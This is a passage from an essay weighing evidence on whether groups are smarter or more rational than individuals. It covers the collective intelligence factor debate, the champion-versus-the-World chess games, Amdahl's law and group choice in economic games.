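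Prediction markets, in which people traded bets on the outcomes, beat ordinary teams by about 20%. Teams of the top 2% of forecasters from the first year beat the markets by 15% to 30%, though partly because their members had been chosen for their skill.

The brainstorming and forecasting experiments probably differ in what the members needed from each other. A person can list ideas without help, so talking to others mainly takes up time. A forecaster may not know that a parliament has just postponed a vote, and a teammate can quickly tell them. Online teams also avoid most of the waiting that held back the brainstormers.

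### A general intelligence of groups

Each of these experiments tested one kind of task, and a group that is good at solving codes might be bad at other tasks. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have a general ability that applies across different kinds of task.

Woolley and colleagues borrowed their method from research on individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number for general intelligence, called g. They looked for an equivalent in groups, which they called c. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making a moral judgment, planning a shopping trip and typing a text.

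To extract the factor, the researchers first correlated the groups' scores on each pair of tasks. A correlation of 0 means that scores on one task don't help predict scores on the other, and 1 means that the scores rise together perfectly. The average correlation was 0.28. The researchers then used factor analysis to find the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between groups. This first factor accounted for 43% of the variation, and the next for only 18%. In a second study of 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%.

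The 43% is less impressive than it sounds. If k tasks all have the same correlation r with each other, the first factor accounts for

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, this gives 42%, almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues found. But with five completely unrelated tasks it gives 20%, so 20% is the figure to compare with, and chance patterns in a small sample push it higher. The researchers' own comparison with random data put the threshold for a real factor at about 28%. Their result clears that threshold, and it falls within the 30% to 50% that is usual for individual intelligence tests.

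The groups' c scores also predicted how well they did on a further task. In the first study, c had a correlation of 0.52 with performance at checkers against a computer. The average intelligence of a group's members had a correlation of only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance in 40 groups. The second study used an architectural design task, and c again predicted performance better than the members' intelligence did.

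Woolley and colleagues then looked for whatever made some groups better than others. Across both studies, the correlation between c and the members' average intelligence was 0.15, and for the most intelligent member it was 0.19. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c. Three other things did:

- Social sensitivity (0.26). The researchers measured this with a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes.
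- Equal turn-taking. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores (−0.41).
- The proportion of women (0.23). This was largely because the women scored higher on social sensitivity.

These are correlations, so they do not show that making people take turns would make a group more intelligent. They are also modest, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation between groups.

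Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, later combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They found strong support for a general factor, which predicted performance on a range of other tasks. How a group worked together predicted its score best, followed by its members' skill and its composition. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), how a group worked together was about twice as important as individual skill. The 2021 study still gives individual skill a larger role than the 2010 paper did.

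### Objections to the factor

Critics have made two objections. The first is that groups have no general ability. Crede and Howardson's *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017) reanalysed data from six samples and concluded that a general factor explains little of the variation in performance across many kinds of group task. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argues that groups are too complex for one general factor, because leadership, communication and decision-making skills all affect what they do. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied to the reanalysis in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

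One version of this objection, that c explains too little of the variation in scores, would also rule out many accepted measures of individual intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) calculated in *g versus c* that c accounts for about 30% of the variation on the average task, well below the 50% that some statisticians recommend for a good factor. But they found the same 30% for g in a sample of people who took an ordinary intelligence test.

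The second objection is that the factor exists but comes from the intelligence of the members. Bates and Gupta (2016) tried to replicate the 2010 results in *Smart groups of smart people* and came to the opposite conclusion. Their three studies involved 312 people, according to a forum summary of the paper, and individual intelligence explained around 80% of the differences in group performance.

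The choice of tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. Bates and Gupta used tasks from conventional intelligence tests, such as completing patterns and filling in missing letters. Woolley and colleagues included typing and planning a shopping trip, where coordination matters more. Blanchard and colleagues tested pairs, also on tasks with one correct answer, and found a correlation of 0.65 between the members' intelligence and the pair's general factor. Some overlap was inevitable, because they measured the members' intelligence with half of a pattern test and used the other half as one of the pair's three tasks. Pairs also need less coordination than larger groups. Still, Blanchard and colleagues found that social sensitivity helped after they accounted for intelligence, while equal turn-taking did not. The pairs that gained most from working together shared their turns less equally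 than the weakest pairs, perhaps because the more knowledgeable partner took the lead.

Whether the factor replicates depends heavily on who runs the study. Rowe, Hattie and Hester's review covered 19 samples, seven of them independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. For example, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, a study by Woolley's team, found that the first factor explained 49% of the variation in groups that met in person and 41% in groups that communicated only by text. An independent team gave different tasks to online groups and found no general factor, and half of the correlations between tasks were not positive (*Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, LSE Business Review, 2017).

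The two sides mostly used different tests, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that either did poor work. It does, however, prevent the large 2021 meta-analysis from settling the dispute. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that the meta-analysis included only studies that used the test battery of Woolley's research programme, and left out other published studies, most of which had reached different conclusions.

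The evidence on prediction is just as mixed. In *g versus c*, performance on a separate task had an average correlation of 0.26 with c and 0.06 with members' average intelligence, but the second figure comes from only five samples. Rowe and colleagues also cite three earlier and broader meta-analyses, which together give a correlation of 0.28 between members' average intelligence and group performance. Together, these figures give no good reason to think that c predicts a group's performance better than its members' intelligence does.

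The 2024 experiment by Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups. A model with two factors, reasoning and knowledge, fitted their results better than a model with one, although neither fitted well by the usual standards. None of Woolley's three predictors was statistically significant. But the correlation for social sensitivity was 0.27, almost the same as in 2010, and with 29 groups a correlation has to be at least about 0.37 to be significant, so the study was too small to refute that part of the original finding.

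Two of the factor's main proponents have since revised their account of its structure. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 22 studies with 1,356 groups, a dataset the same size as the 2021 one, and found strong support for a hierarchy with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning. Such a hierarchy can still have a general factor at the top, as standard models of individual intelligence do, but it implies that two groups with the same overall score may be good at different things.

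### Why the factor does not compare groups with people

The factor c measures how groups differ from each other, so even if Woolley and colleagues are right about everything, it does not show that groups are more intelligent than individuals. If every group in their experiments had scored ten points lower on every task, all the correlations would have stayed the same, and so would c. The groups could have done worse than their least able members and still produced the same c.

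The same is true of g, which ranks people against other people. To use it to show that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, researchers would have to give chimpanzees some of the same tests. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, accordingly separates research on c from research on synergy, the extra performance a group can gain from working together.

To compare groups with individuals, researchers would have to give a wide range of tasks to both and choose a baseline. Woolley and colleagues came close in their second study, when they had 63 people do the architectural design task alone. They reported that intelligence predicted how well these people did, but they didn't report whether the groups did better.

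## Can many people together outthink the best individual?

The groups that beat their best members in these experiments had three to five people, and none faced a world-class opponent. DeWitt's claim is about whole countries and the most capable person alive. The closest thing to a test of it is a series of exhibition chess games in which a champion played against "the World", the organisers' name for a team of anyone on the internet who wanted to vote on its moves.

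### Three champions against the internet

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Anand, 2024 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | over 50,000 | 68,969 | over 143,000 |
| Voting rule | most votes wins | most votes wins | most votes wins |
| Time | 48 hours for one move by each side | 29 days for the whole game | 24 hours for each side's move |
| Advisers | four young players | four coaches | five coaches |
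| Chess programs | both sides used them | unknown | unknown |
| Result | Kasparov won in 62 moves | Anand won in 24 moves | draw in 32 or 33 moves |

Garry Kasparov, the leading player of the 1990s, played his game on a Microsoft website. He had 12 hours to choose each move. The advisers then had 12 hours to write recommendations, the public had 18 hours to discuss and vote, and the organisers took six hours to check the votes. Microsoft said more than 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Some of them barely knew the game, and on one turn 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

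An earlier champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an online crowd in 1996. The World did much better in 1999, largely because one of its advisers, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, organised its analysis. She collected the best ideas from the public forum into a tree of possible moves and replies, so that people could stop re-examining moves already refuted. Stronger players, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began sending her their analysis. From move 10 to move 50, the World played every move she recommended. At move 18 the other three advisers all preferred a different move, and hers still won the vote by 43% to 35%.

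Kasparov said afterwards that he had really been playing against Krush's management team. Krush disagreed, because many other people had contributed to her recommendations. Both sides also used chess programs, but the programs of 1999 were unreliable for long-term planning. Kasparov thought the World had probably trusted them too much at one point.

The World lost because of mistakes late in the game. The Spectator's *End of The World* (2024) reports that the World could still have drawn at move 54 with a move that modern programs find, but the voters pushed a pawn instead. Crowther (2025), in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, blames the voting system, under which most voters ignored the best advice at a key moment.

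Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, had a much easier time against voters in 2024. They too had coaches who analysed the position, but he won in only 24 moves, as Green reports in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*. On move 14 the voters captured a pawn with their queen, which also protected one of their own pawns and threatened another of Anand's. The move looked attractive, but it allowed a crushing attack. Most players are tempted by such a move for the same reasons, so adding more voters doesn't cancel the error.

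Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, was expected to win just as easily. Chess.com, which hosted the game, recalled in *Announcing GothamChess Vs. The World Starting September 30* that it had thought he would "almost definitely" win. Instead, the World forced a draw by repeating the position three times. The game lasted 32 moves according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, and 33 according to Crowther.

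Unlike the other two games, the 2025 game used Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting arrangements. The voters therefore couldn't look up good opening moves, but Carlsen couldn't lead them into an opening he knew better, as Anand had done. It is hard to say which side this helped more.

The World nearly lost a piece on move five, when 35% of the voters chose a bishop move that would have given it away. That move finished only 700 votes behind the one played. The players cast 508,000 votes in all, or about 16,000 per move, so only about one in nine of the 143,000 players voted on an average move.

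By 2025, a chess program on an ordinary phone was much stronger than Carlsen, and a few hundred voters consulting one could have swung a close vote. Nobody can tell from the results how many used one. But any modern program would have rejected the bishop move at once, so a large share of the voters must have chosen for themselves.

### Why the crowd did better when it could see the votes

Condorcet's theorem assumes that people vote independently. The voters in the Carlsen game didn't, because they could see how others were voting before deciding, and this probably helped them.

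Dane Mattson, one of the World's coaches, describes how the team chose its moves in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, posted under his username, Fischwitsch. Early voters often favored moves that attacked something immediately. When a bad move was leading, the coaches and stronger players explained the problem in the forum and asked people to support a particular alternative. These appeals defeated a pawn move on move eight by just over 600 votes. Four turns later, the voters chose the same pawn move against the coaches' advice. Carlsen was pleased at first but later decided the move was good.

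Chess.com has since hidden the votes until people cast their own. It says in *Julien Song Takes On The World Starting May 4* that this has brought the crowd's strength closer to that of its average player. One would expect this result if visible votes had let a few strong players correct many weak ones. Visible votes could also make a crowd play worse if it was following bad advice.

The World has lost badly in two later games. Levy Rozman, an international master, one rank below grandmaster, checkmated 225,054 opponents in 41 moves. The crowd kept voting to exchange pieces whatever the forum advised (TarjeiJS, *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*). Judit Polgar, a grandmaster who had retired more than a decade earlier, then beat over 77,000 people in 27 moves (TarjeiJS, *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*). Chess.com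 doesn't say when it began hiding votes, so hiding them may not explain both defeats.

### What the draw changes

Kasparov's win has become a standard example in arguments that companies are not superintelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, cites it in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, also uses it. They take it to show that, at some tasks, adding people to a group barely improves its performance.

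The draw with Carlsen refutes the strongest version of that argument, that a crowd can't match the best player alive. Kasparov's win wasn't strong evidence for that claim, since a different vote on move 54 could have led to a draw.

Yudkowsky's own claim is more modest. He imagines a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010, before computers could beat professional players. The company could choose its strongest player, but he thinks it "would probably not play very far above that individual level". The World's draw with Carlsen is consistent with this. The World's coaches included a grandmaster, Benjamin Bok, and he or another strong player, playing alone with a day for each move, might also have drawn. Without such a game for comparison, we can't tell whether the crowd outperformed its best member.

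A single draw is also weak evidence of equal strength, because a weaker player can often draw by avoiding risks. Carlsen said the World had played very soundly but had not chosen the most enterprising moves. The World lost four of the five games and drew one.

### Tasks that split and tasks that do not

Yudkowsky contrasts Go with designing an airliner, which Boeing would do far better than any one of its engineers working alone. He concludes that companies are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, but perform somewhere between below-average and very able humans at other work.

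Designing an airliner is easy to divide among teams because one can design the landing gear while another designs the wiring, as long as both keep to an agreed weight and shape. Playing Go or chess is harder to divide because a player has to see how an attack on one side of the board affects the defence of the other, and can't choose the next move until the opponent has replied.

The 1999 game suggests that the division is a matter of degree. Chess moves come in sequence, but people can share the work of choosing each one. One person could examine a queen exchange while another examined a pawn advance, and Krush's tree combined their findings. Designing an airliner, meanwhile, includes decisions that have to fit together, such as the aircraft's size and engines.

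Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often worse strategists than their smartest employee. Miles similarly says that when a company outsmarts its competitors, it is usually because a few of its decision-makers are unusually clever. Both claims are plausible, but neither writer offers data. A company's strategy depends on information about costs, customers and technology that no single employee has, so it probably benefits more from a large staff than Go does.

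### How a company combines its people's abilities

According to Miles, the first thing a company can gain from having many people is specialisation. A rocket company can employ an expert on engines, another on aerodynamics and another on electronics. Together they can design a better rocket than any one of them could, because nobody is that good at everything. The company's abilities are broader than any person's, but in each specialism it is only as good as its expert.

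A company can also ask many people for ideas and use the best one. Miles models this by giving each idea a quality score. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If the ideas are independent and the company always recognises the best, its expected score is as follows:

| People asked | Expected score of the best idea |
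|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

These are the exact results for the bell curve Miles describes. His own simulation gave lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which roughly fits a standard deviation of 10. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. In the exact results, the first hundred people add 50 points and the next nine hundred add only 15. For seven billion people, a case Miles leaves open, the result would be just under 230 if the bell curve still holds at such extremes.

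He points out that even this is too optimistic, because people tend to have similar ideas and a company can't always tell which is best. To add the second problem to the model, suppose the managers' assessments contain random errors as large as the differences between the ideas. The idea they choose from a hundred will then score 135 on average instead of 150. If they can't judge the ideas at all, their choice will average 100 however many people they ask.

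Judging an idea is usually easier than having it, but Miles argues that the two often require similar skills. For example, only someone who knows a great deal about designing rockets can tell from the blueprints that a rocket is badly designed, though anyone can tell once it explodes.

His example of an idea that people would fail to recognise is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it turned out to be very strong. Miles thinks a company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected it, even if an employee had suggested it.

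People can extend this limit by explaining their ideas. On move 10 against Kasparov, Krush proposed a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. She analysed it and persuaded another adviser to recommend it, and it won 53% of the vote. Kasparov called it a great move. A group can therefore adopt an idea that few of its members would have recognised on their own, if someone can show them why it works, which AlphaGo could not do for move 37.

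Finally, a company can work faster than a person in the sense of having higher throughput. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to complete one piece. Mailing a disk full of data has high throughput because a lot of data arrives at once, but high latency because nothing arrives for days. Similarly, a company can process thousands of insurance claims a day but may take weeks to answer a letter about one of them.

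### The limits on adding people

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s for machines with several processors, makes the division between the two kinds of task exact. Suppose that a fraction s of a task has to be done in sequence and that n workers can share the rest equally. They will finish sooner than one worker by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/s.

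| Workers | 1% in sequence | 10% in sequence | 50% in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 times faster | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 50 times | 9.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 | 91 times | 9.9 times | 2.0 times |
| Upper limit | 100 times | 10 times | 2 times |

For example, suppose a project would take one person 1,000 days, including 100 days of work that has to happen in sequence. A thousand people could finish the other 900 days' work in less than a day, but the project would still take almost 101 days. Adding the last 900 people would save only about eight days.

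The law assumes that the task stays the same size. But an organisation with more people often takes on a bigger task, such as testing fifty wing designs in the time it used to take to test one. The law therefore limits how quickly a group can finish a particular job much more than it limits how much the group can do.

It also leaves out the time people spend talking to each other. In a group of n people, each person could talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

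n(n − 1)/2.

Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950, so a group ten times larger has 110 times as many possible two-person conversations.

If every pair really has to talk, extra people eventually slow the work down. Suppose that each pair in the 1,000-day project needs a tenth of a day to coordinate, and that different pairs can meet at the same time. The project will then take

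100 + 900/n + 0.1(n − 1) days.

The work is fastest with about 95 people, who finish in 119 days. A thousand people would need 201 days, because each of them would spend almost 100 days in meetings.

Organisations avoid most of these conversations by using a hierarchy. If everyone in a group of a hundred except the person at the top reports to one manager, the group needs only 99 links instead of 4,950. But an idea may have to pass through several managers, any of whom can fail to see its value. Similarly, thousands of people could contribute through Krush in the 1999 game without talking to each other, but the World depended heavily on her judgment.

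### Breadth, volume, reliability and the best single idea

DeWitt's claim that a country is more intelligent than any individual is most convincing if intelligence means breadth. No one can perform heart surgery, design a bridge and translate Finnish poetry as well as the best specialists in a large country can. The claim also holds if intelligence means the amount of intellectual work done, though adding people brings diminishing returns when the work has to be done in sequence or needs a lot of coordination.

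Groups can be more reliable too, if their members check each other's work. If two inspectors each independently miss a tenth of the faults in an aircraft, together they miss only one in a hundred. But a large group can still be unreliable over a long sequence of decisions. A chess team that avoids serious mistakes on 98% of its moves has only a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without one. The crowd that played Polgar made one bad decision in the opening and never recovered.

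The evidence is weakest for the claim that a group's best idea will be far better than anything its ablest member could think of. Groups did beat the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems, so a group is not strictly limited to what its best member can do. People can improve each other's ideas, and a large group is more likely to contain someone who has a good one. But in Miles's model this second advantage grows slowly with group size, and the group still has to recognise the idea and act on it. On a problem that can't be divided into parts, a country of fifty million people may do little better than its most gifted citizen working with a few good colleagues.

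## Do groups choose more consistently and more selfishly than individuals?

A group that can solve hard problems may still lack settled goals. Chiang assumes that companies pursue only one goal when he compares them to a strawberry-obsessed AI. Many economists hold a milder view, that groups behave more like the rational, self-interested agent in economic models than individuals do.

### Circular preferences

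Someone with circular preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each look like an improvement, which philosophers call a money pump. Suppose a cyclist prefers a blue bicycle to a green one, a red one to a blue one, and a green one to a red one, and will pay $5 for any swap she likes. She starts with the green bicycle. A dealer swaps it for the blue one, then the red one, then the green one again, and collects $5 each time, so she ends up with the bicycle she started with and $15 less.

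A cyclist with a good memory might refuse the third trade. But then she would keep a red bicycle although she prefers the green one, so her preferences would no longer explain what she does.

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose three councillors must decide what to build on an empty site:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
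| Councillor 1 | park | library | car park |
| Councillor 2 | library | car park | park |
| Councillor 3 | car park | park | library |

Each councillor has a consistent ranking. But a majority prefers the park to the library (councillors 1 and 3), the library to the car park (1 and 2), and the car park to the park (2 and 3). If the council has plans for a park, it will vote to pay an architect £5,000 to redraw them as a car park, another £5,000 to change the car park to a library, and a third £5,000 to change the library back to a park.

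Councils usually avoid this by refusing to reopen a question once they have voted on it. The result then depends on the order of the votes, because whichever option the chair holds back until the last vote will win. A chair who wants the library can put the park against the car park first. The car park wins, and then loses to the library.

Cycles need not be common. If three people each ranked three options at random, about 6% of the possible combinations of rankings (12 of 216) would produce a cycle. A group with an odd number of members can't produce one if the options lie along a line, such as a low, medium or high budget, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

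### Arrow's theorem

Better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when two or more people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever consistent rankings the members have.
- It always gives the group a consistent ranking.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group does too.
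- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting breaks the second condition, as the council shows. A points system, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, gives a consistent ranking but breaks the fourth. On the council, all three options would tie with three points each. Suppose Councillor 2 then decides that the car park is worse than the park. Nobody has changed their mind about which of the park and the library is better, but the park now beats the library by four points to three. Councillor 2, who wants the library, therefore has a reason to lie by still ranking the park last.

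Many organisations come close to giving up the last condition by letting one person decide. The group's choices are then only as consistent as that person's. If a firm's founder wants rapid expansion in spring and tight limits on spending in autumn, the firm's goals change too. A group can still become more consistent than its average member by choosing an unusually steady leader, but it loses whatever the other members' views would have added.

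Arrow's theorem shows what can go wrong when groups choose, but it doesn't show how often this happens. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) points out that the theorem also doesn't apply directly to most laboratory groups, because experimenters usually let groups talk until they agree instead of imposing a voting rule.

### Are groups more consistent in practice?

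Groups make fewer errors of logic than individuals. In one problem, people read that Linda studied philosophy, cares about social justice and has protested against nuclear power. They are then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (2012) reports that 85% of individuals chose it in early research, and that pairs and groups of three make the mistake less often.

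The results are less favourable when people choose between gambles. Economists usually test consistency here against expected utility theory, which says that a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices in which many people violate it:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
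| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Many people take the safer option in Choice 1 and the riskier one in Choice 2. But Choice 2 only removes an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in Choice 1, and that should not change which option is better.

*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* describes an experiment that separated the effects of discussion from those of voting. Groups were less likely than individuals to choose a plainly inferior gamble, such as a 20% chance of a prize when they could have had a 30% chance of the same prize, and both discussion and voting contributed to this improvement. On Allais's problem, discussion made almost no difference, and voting moved groups further from expected utility theory.

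Condorcet's arithmetic may explain this, because majority voting strengthens whatever preferences most people already have, whether or not those preferences are consistent with each other. If 70% of people prefer the safer option in Choice 1, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer it 78% of the time. The same is true of the riskier option in Choice 2 if 70% of people prefer it.

Other experiments have also given mixed results. In *Suggested further reading*, an annotated list of research, Charness and Sutter describe two experiments that found no systematic difference in how often groups and individuals violated expected utility theory. Kugler and colleagues cite another experiment in which groups made fewer errors than individuals when choosing between gambles, and larger groups made fewer still. Groups are also less overconfident than individuals, by 24% in one experiment.

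### Where groups do worse

Some biases are stronger in groups. One is the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option changes people's preference between two others. Suppose an employer is torn between a candidate with better qualifications and one with more experience. A third candidate who is slightly worse than the first in every respect has no chance of getting the job, but makes the first look better. Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment with imaginary hiring decisions in which such decoys influenced groups more than individuals.

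This may happen because group members have to give each other reasons, and a decoy gives them one, since the first candidate is clearly better than the decoy. Similarly, investment clubs are more likely than individual investors to choose shares that they can give a good reason for buying, although such reasons don't improve the clubs' returns.

Groups can also find it harder to abandon a failing plan. In a 1993 experiment by Glen Whyte, participants decided whether to put more money into a project that had already cost a lot. The extra money might have rescued the project but was more likely to make things worse. Groups made the mistake of continuing more often than individuals did.

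Discussion also tends to push people towards extremes. In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise someone choosing between a difficult problem with a large reward and several easy problems with small rewards. After discussion, groups recommended the difficult problem, the riskier choice, more often than individuals had. Later researchers found that groups sometimes become more cautious instead, and in experiments with lotteries, groups have been more cautious than individuals, less cautious or no different. The evidence is much stronger for the general finding that discussion intensifies the views people already hold. A group can be consistent and still end up with a more extreme view than most of its members held beforehand.

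Groupthink is the theory that close-knit groups make bad decisions because members avoid criticising each other. Kugler and colleagues note that experiments on groupthink have seldom documented the bad decisions the theory predicts.

### Anticipating what others will do

Groups look more rational in games, where the best choice depends on what other players do. In the "beauty contest", everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. If everyone works that out, the best choice is 22, and so on down to zero. Groups and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, but groups moved towards zero faster in later rounds, and larger groups moved faster than smaller ones.

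Cooper and Kagel (2004), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, used a harder game to compare students playing alone with teams of two. One player is a firm with a monopoly, and the other decides whether to enter its market. The monopolist has either high or low costs, with equal probability, and chooses an output from 1 to 7. The rival sees the output but not the costs. It wants to enter against a high-cost firm and stay out against a low-cost one. The monopolist's payoffs for three of the outputs were:

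| Output | High costs, rival enters | High costs, rival stays out | Low costs, rival enters | Low costs, rival stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 168 | 444 | 276 | 568 |
| 4 | 132 | 408 | 352 | 628 |
| 6 | −188 | −38 | 316 | 592 |

A monopolist that ignores the rival will choose 2 if its costs are high and 4 if they are low, so the rival can tell which kind of firm it faces. In the easier version of the game, a rival that can't tell the difference does better on average by staying out. A high-cost firm should therefore imitate a low-cost one by choosing 4, and earn 408 instead of 168.

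In the harder version, a rival unsure of the firm's costs does better by entering, so a low-cost firm has to prove that its costs are low to keep the rival out. It can do this by choosing 6, which a high-cost firm would never choose because it would lose money whatever the rival did. The low-cost firm then earns 592, rather than the 352 it would earn if it chose 4 and the rival entered.

The two students on a team discussed each move by instant message. In the easier version, teams began to play strategically sooner than individuals, but their lead was modest and shrank with practice. They also did worse than the any-solver formula predicts for two people working separately. In the harder version, they matched or beat the formula. In one set of games, experienced teams made the strategic choice 88% of the time, compared with the predicted 71%. But rivals in the team sessions gave them a stronger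 incentive to play well. Cooper and Kagel estimated that without this incentive, teams would have made the strategic choice 63% of the time, which is too close to 71% to show that they did worse than predicted.

The clearest difference between individuals and teams appeared when players who had practised the easier version switched to the harder one. Individuals with this practice did worse than beginners, apparently because they had learned a habit that no longer worked, while teams with it did better than beginners. The teams' messages help to explain the difference. In the easier version, 27 new teams discussed the game from the rival's point of view before or when they first played strategically, and none of them went back to playing naively.

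Even so, teams could settle on a poor outcome. In *Equilibrium selection in signaling games with teams* (2009), Cooper and Kagel report that teams violated one of the most basic refinements of game theory, under which players recognise that nobody sensible would choose an option that always does worse than another. The teams seem to have learned quickly from experience, but to have been no better than individuals at reasoning out the whole game in advance.

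These games mostly test whether players can predict each other, so they measure intelligence more than coherence. A player who makes the naive choice may have stable goals but fail to foresee how the rival will react.

### Selfishness

*Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) concludes that groups are more likely than individuals to follow the standard predictions of game theory. Those predictions assume that players care only about their own winnings. Someone who always shares money equally is entirely consistent, but an economist using this standard would count every equal split as irrational. Evidence that groups choose more selfishly therefore doesn't show that they choose more consistently.

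In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Two purely selfish players would agree on a division that gave the second almost nothing, since even a penny is better than nothing. But most people offer 40% to 50%, and many reject low offers.

In the experiments that Bornstein and Yaniv, in *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, report, male students played either alone or in groups of three, with the same money at stake for each person. Groups had up to ten minutes to talk. A second experiment added sealed envelopes, so that even the experimenters who carried the offers did not know what was in them. Each experiment had ten proposals from individuals and ten from groups:

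| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average share demanded, first experiment | 51% | 61% |
| Average share demanded, second experiment | 56% | 67% |
| Proposed an equal split, both experiments | 60% | 30% |
| Demanded 70% or more, both experiments | 5% | 45% |

Groups clearly asked for more than individuals did. But they were far from purely selfish, since they still offered the other side a third or more of the money on average.

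Bornstein and Yaniv considered whether the groups were just more aggressive. Aggressive groups should reject low offers as well as make them. But only one group rejected an offer, and three groups accepted just 20%, while the one individual offered 20% turned it down. Bornstein and Yaniv concluded that the groups were more rational in the economist's sense, though two rejections among forty offers are weak evidence for this. They also suggested that proposers might have expected low offers to succeed because only a majority of the other group would have to agree.

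In the dictator game, the second player can't reject the offer, so fear of rejection can't influence it. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found that groups of three gave away almost 40% less than individuals. But an earlier experiment by Cason and Mui found that pairs were at least as generous as individuals, and that the more generous partner had more influence on the decision. Cason and Mui's participants talked face to face and collected their money at the front of a room, while the groups of three communicated by computer. People may be less willing to propose something selfish when everyone can see who they are.

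The same thing happened in an experiment on wages. The "employer" chose a wage, and the "worker" then chose how much effort to make. Effort cost the worker money, and the employer couldn't demand it. Groups made more effort than individuals when they talked face to face, but not when they talked by computer.

Greater selfishness can leave everyone poorer. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends $10 and gets $15 back, both have gained. Groups usually send less than individuals and return somewhat less, so they miss some of this gain.

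Groups don't always act in their own financial interest. In the "joy of destruction" game, a player can give up 10% of their own money to destroy half of someone else's. A purely selfish player would never do this. But according to a 2019 column in Naked Capitalism, groups behaved more antisocially than individuals, which looks more like hostility than rational self-interest.

### Competition between groups

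Psychologists have studied hostility between groups mainly with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get, say, $3 each, and if neither does, they get $1 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $5. Whatever the other does, each player gets more by refusing to cooperate, but both get less if they both refuse than if they both cooperate.

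Groups refuse to cooperate more often than individuals do. *Beyond the Group Mind*, a meta-analysis by Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, combined 130 comparisons from situations in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Interactions between groups were generally more competitive than those between individuals, though the size of the difference depended on the circumstances. Japanese researchers have found the same effect, so it isn't limited to Western students.

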